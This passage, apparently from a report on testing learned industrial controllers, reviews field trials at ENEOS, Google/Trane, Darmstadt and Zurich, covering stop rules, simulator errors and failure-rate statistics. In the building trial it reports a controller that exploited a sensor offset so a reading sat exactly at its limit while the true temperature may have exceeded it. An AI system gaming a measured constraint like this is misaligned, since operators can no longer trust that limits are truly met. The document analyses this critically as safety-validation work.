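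For the next six months, the policy proposed an action every 15 minutes, or about 17,500 in total. Operators reviewed the proposals and entered the ones they accepted by hand. A good record at this stage therefore reflects the operators' judgment as well as the policy's. If operators rejected 5% of the proposals, about 880 were never tried on the plant, and those are the ones most likely to cause trouble once nobody is checking. Engineers should run each rejected proposal in the simulator to find out whether the operator or the policy was right.

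A controller's advice works only if operators have time to consider it. In the hypothetical reactor, the controller chooses an action every 10 seconds, so operators could review a proposed temperature target but not each valve movement.

The policy took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. The companies had required at least 30 days, and the run ended because of scheduled maintenance, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). During the run, nervous operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The lack of takeovers therefore depends partly on the answers they got. The trial rules should let any operator stop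 the policy without asking permission.

In the year that followed, steam use for this task was about 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the technology had been in use for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager reported no problems related to the model. All of this comes from the two companies, through press releases, a customer story, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, and a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. These accounts leave out how often the policy came close to a limit and how often the rule-based limits corrected it.

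### Limited control and stop rules

When the policy first takes control, engineers can limit how far it moves the valve and restrict it to certain loads and times of day. These restrictions reduce the possible harm, but they also weaken the evidence. If the policy's valve position can differ from the PID controller's by only 5 percentage points, the PID controller still largely determines the position. Engineers should therefore widen the range in steps and repeat the observation period after each one.

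Google and Trane's stop rules are a useful model. The old rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller's settings took effect only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned automatically to the old controller if the learned one broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also stop the learned controller by hand, and Trane then had to turn the switch again to restart it.

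A heating network in Darmstadt used a more lenient rule, under which the learned controller resumed automatically once temperatures were back in range. This is reasonable where an hour of low temperatures does little damage. On a reactor, the same rule could make control switch repeatedly between a policy that overheats the liquid and a fallback that cools it, so an engineer should find the cause of the overheating before the policy resumes.

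For the invented reactor, the PID controller might take over under any of these conditions:

- the reading reaches 91 °C while rising by 1 °C a minute, because a controller can recover from that rise only up to a true 92 °C and the thermometer may be 1 °C low
- the safety filter changes the policy's actions for five minutes without a break
- no new reading or action arrives for 30 seconds

The trial also needs a rule for deciding when the plant's results no longer fit the simulation. Suppose the simulated test supported a failure rate of at most 1% of days. Two or more failed days in the first 30 would have a probability of at most 3.6%. Engineers should stop the trial at the second failure and look for an error in the simulator, even if neither failure did any harm.

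### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a learned controller tested at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory, which has full-scale heating equipment. The controller performed better than the existing rules in simulation but worse on the real network.

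The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. It also has a gas boiler, a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge, and a buffer tank. Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of the four controllable units. A mask enforced a three-hour minimum running time for the heat and power units. Local control logic still operated the pumps and valves, and the rule-based controller took over if the buffer tank became too hot or too cold.

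The simulator combined physical equations with the plant's control logic, and the researchers calibrated it with measured data. Over a two-day check, its totals were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several fitted constants reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for errors elsewhere in the model or in the measurements.

| | Rules, 90 simulated days | Policy, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Policy, 3 real days |
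|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, ct/kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature shortfall, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Running time (wear measure), hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, g/kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The policy was 18% cheaper than the rules in simulation but 4% more expensive on the plant. Its temperature shortfall was slightly smaller than the rules' in simulation but more than three times as large on the plant. On the plant, it still did better than the rules only on CO₂, where its advantage shrank from 9% in simulation to about 1%.

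The problem was hard to foresee from the calibration. The errors of 5 to 6%, which look small beside an 18% saving, were in two-day totals, and a total can be right while the temperatures are wrong. For example, if a simulator overstates the heat supply by 2 kilowatts for six hours and then understates it by the same amount for another six, the total is exactly right. But after the first six hours, a tank holding 5 cubic metres of water would be about 2 °C too warm in the simulation.

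A check with the old controller would have been equally reassuring, because its rules had a shortfall of 1.1 K both in simulation and on the plant. The simulator predicted the shortfall much less accurately under the policy, which, unlike the rules, constantly switched the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit.

Lademann and colleagues give three reasons why the policy failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. It received no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and discounting reduced the value of later savings. But the policy behaved the same way in simulation, where it still beat the rules, so these reasons don't explain why it did worse than the rules on the plant. The researchers attribute that result to the simulator. The storage tank is a likely source of error because its water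 forms layers of different temperatures, and three sensors were too few to determine accurately how much heat it held. Errors in that part of the model especially affect a policy that charges and discharges the tank all the time.

Each controller also ran on the plant only once, for three days. The researchers matched the heat and electricity demand for both runs but could not match the starting temperatures. More heat in the tank at the start could easily account for a cost difference of 0.3 ct/kWh.

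A cold start is less likely to explain the temperature shortfall. If the reported figure is a simple average over time, the policy's extra 2.4 K of shortfall adds up to 173 degree-hours over the 72 hours. A cold start could explain that only if it left the supply 15 K too cold for more than 11 hours. Even so, a single run does not show whether the shortfall was typical.

Engineers could tell these explanations apart by simulating the same three days from the recorded starting temperatures. If the simulator also produced a shortfall of about 3.5 K, that would mean the real conditions were harder than those in the 90 simulated days. A result near 0.9 K would point to an error in the simulator. The data for this comparison are public. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains demand and price records at one-minute resolution,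 and simulated and real results for the learned controller and two alternatives.

### Trials in buildings

Google and Trane ran longer trials, alternating daily between the learned controller and the rule-based one for three months at each of two sites. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at a university's cooling plant and 13% less in a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover. Leaving out those two hours is sensible for measuring energy use, but a safety analysis needs them because handovers are among the riskiest moments.

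The constraints caused more trouble than the energy comparison. The learned controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and the facility managers had never had to write such limits down. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The team also found that the old controller sometimes took actions the learned controller was not allowed to take, and worked with Trane to relax those limits. Correcting a bad limit is right, but violation counts from before and after the change are then not comparable. Overall, the learned controller met the limits about as often as the old one did.

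One way the controller saved energy shows the risk of checking sensor readings instead of the plant's true state. The supply water was supposed to read 45 °F (7.2 °C) or lower on a central sensor. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the central one, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the central reading to exactly 45 °F. The researchers describe this as correcting for a miscalibrated sensor. But if the central sensor was the faulty one, the water was actually at 47 °F, above its limit.

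The evidence has other gaps. The trials took place as the weather changed between warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smallest on hot days with high loads, when the equipment also has the least spare capacity. The team had no accurate simulator and could not run long side-by-side tests, so they could not measure how much each improvement helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the two trials as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

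Silvestri and colleagues trained a policy to operate the valve of a cooled ceiling in the Zurich office, and it performed better there than the simulation had predicted. In simulation, it reduced temperature violations by 20 to 26% compared with three rule-based controllers. In the real office, violations were about 68% lower than under the best of those controllers, with no overall increase in energy use.

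The real-world comparison is weak because the rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, while the learned controllers ran for most of July and August. To adjust for weather, the researchers divided each day's violations by that day's temperature and sunshine values. Violations on a day with a quarter of the average sunshine therefore count about four times as much, so one cloudy day can dominate the six-day baseline. The researchers also excluded days with at least 2.5 hours of connection loss, which is fair to the policy but leaves out conditions that the occupants experienced.

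In *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026) skipped simulation and had their controllers learn directly in several occupied buildings on a district heating network over a full heating season. They report no loss of comfort. Buildings warm and cool slowly, and a poor decision wastes some energy or reduces comfort instead of causing a runaway reaction, so the result is weak support for letting a controller learn directly on a chemical plant.

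The reported saving depended heavily on the baseline. Heating energy was 7.9% lower than in the previous year, which was warmer, but 29.7% lower than the average of several earlier years. Alternating daily between the reinforcement-learning controller and the existing one, as Google and Trane did, would have given a clearer comparison, although heat stored in the walls can carry over from one day to the next.

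### Changes that call for new tests

A test result applies to one policy on one plant. After a change, engineers have to decide how far back in the sequence to go:

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New or retrained policy | the full simulated test |
| New equipment, or a different supply temperature | update and validate the simulator, then the full simulated test |
| New price structure or product | check the reward, and retrain if necessary |
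| Cleaned heat exchanger or recalibrated sensor | shadow mode, if the tests already covered the jump |
| New control software or network | real hardware with the simulated plant |

Even a small change to a plant can require retraining its controller. Midway through the Zurich trial, the building's operators lowered the temperature of the cooling water from 19 to 18 °C, which raised the cooling power at the same valve opening from about 600 to 750 watts. Silvestri and colleagues trained a new policy for the remaining weeks. According to Lademann and colleagues, gradual wear, extra components and new energy tariffs can also require an updated simulator and retraining.

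It is not entirely clear what changed at ENEOS. Yokogawa (2023) states that the same control model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day (840-hour) run, and that staff were already working on another. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the plant did not use a single unchanged policy for both that run and the later years.

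Google's controller is an extreme case because the team retrained its model every day, so no fixed policy existed long enough to collect a meaningful record. Automatic checks can catch a bad update before it reaches the plant, and the previous version should stay available. For a plant with serious hazards, it is safer to freeze the policy and retrain it only at planned intervals, with a full test each time.

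### What clean operating hours prove

The zero-failure rule from the simulated tests also applies to time on the plant. After T hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/T per hour. The 840 hours at ENEOS give a limit of about 1 failure in 280 hours. Four years without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, would lower the limit to about 1 in 12,000 hours.

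The integrity levels for safety functions in continuous use are also rates per hour, so they allow a direct comparison:

| Dangerous failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time on one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 280 hours | 840 | 35 days |
| 1 in 12,000 hours | 36,000 | about 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 hours, the threshold for SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours, the threshold for SIL 2 | 3,000,000 | 342 years |

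Even four years of operation without a failure fall short of the evidence needed for SIL 1 by a factor of more than eight. They also cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, the lowest that IEC 61511 lets an ordinary control system claim. The ENEOS controller does not have to meet an integrity level because separate interlocks protect the column, but its record could not justify removing any of them.

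The four-year figure is optimistic, partly because maintenance shutdowns reduce the operating hours. If engineers replaced the policy halfway through, the current version has run for only two years, and its limit is about 1 in 6,000 hours. "No model-related problems" is also a vaguer standard than the one for the first 35 days, which was no takeover and no off-specification product.

The formula also assumes that a failure is equally likely in any hour. The 840 hours all fell in one winter, so they provide almost no evidence about summer. Even four years contain only four summers, so they can easily miss a heatwave that comes once in ten years.

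Pooling data from several plants would give results sooner. Thirty-four columns running the same policy could collect 300,000 hours in about a year, but those hours could be combined only if the columns were similar enough for a clean hour at one to count as evidence about the others.

Published trials are also a biased sample, because companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure. Suppose ten companies each try a policy that fails on average once every 840 hours. Each has a 37% chance of running for 35 days without a failure, so about four of them could truthfully announce a run without failures. A reader who added up those four runs would count 3,360 hours without a failure and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,120 hours. The true rate is higher, at 1 in 840, and the ten trials together had about ten failures.

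Nobody knows how many trials of learned plant controllers have gone unreported. The clearest disappointment, the Darmstadt trial, comes from a university's research factory rather than a commercial plant, which may be a sign that companies report fewer of their failures. Companies could reduce this bias by announcing trials, and the rules for stopping them, before they begin. Until they do, a buyer can ask the supplier for the total number of installations, their combined hours under the policy's control, and a list of every time an operator or a safety layer had to stop the policy.
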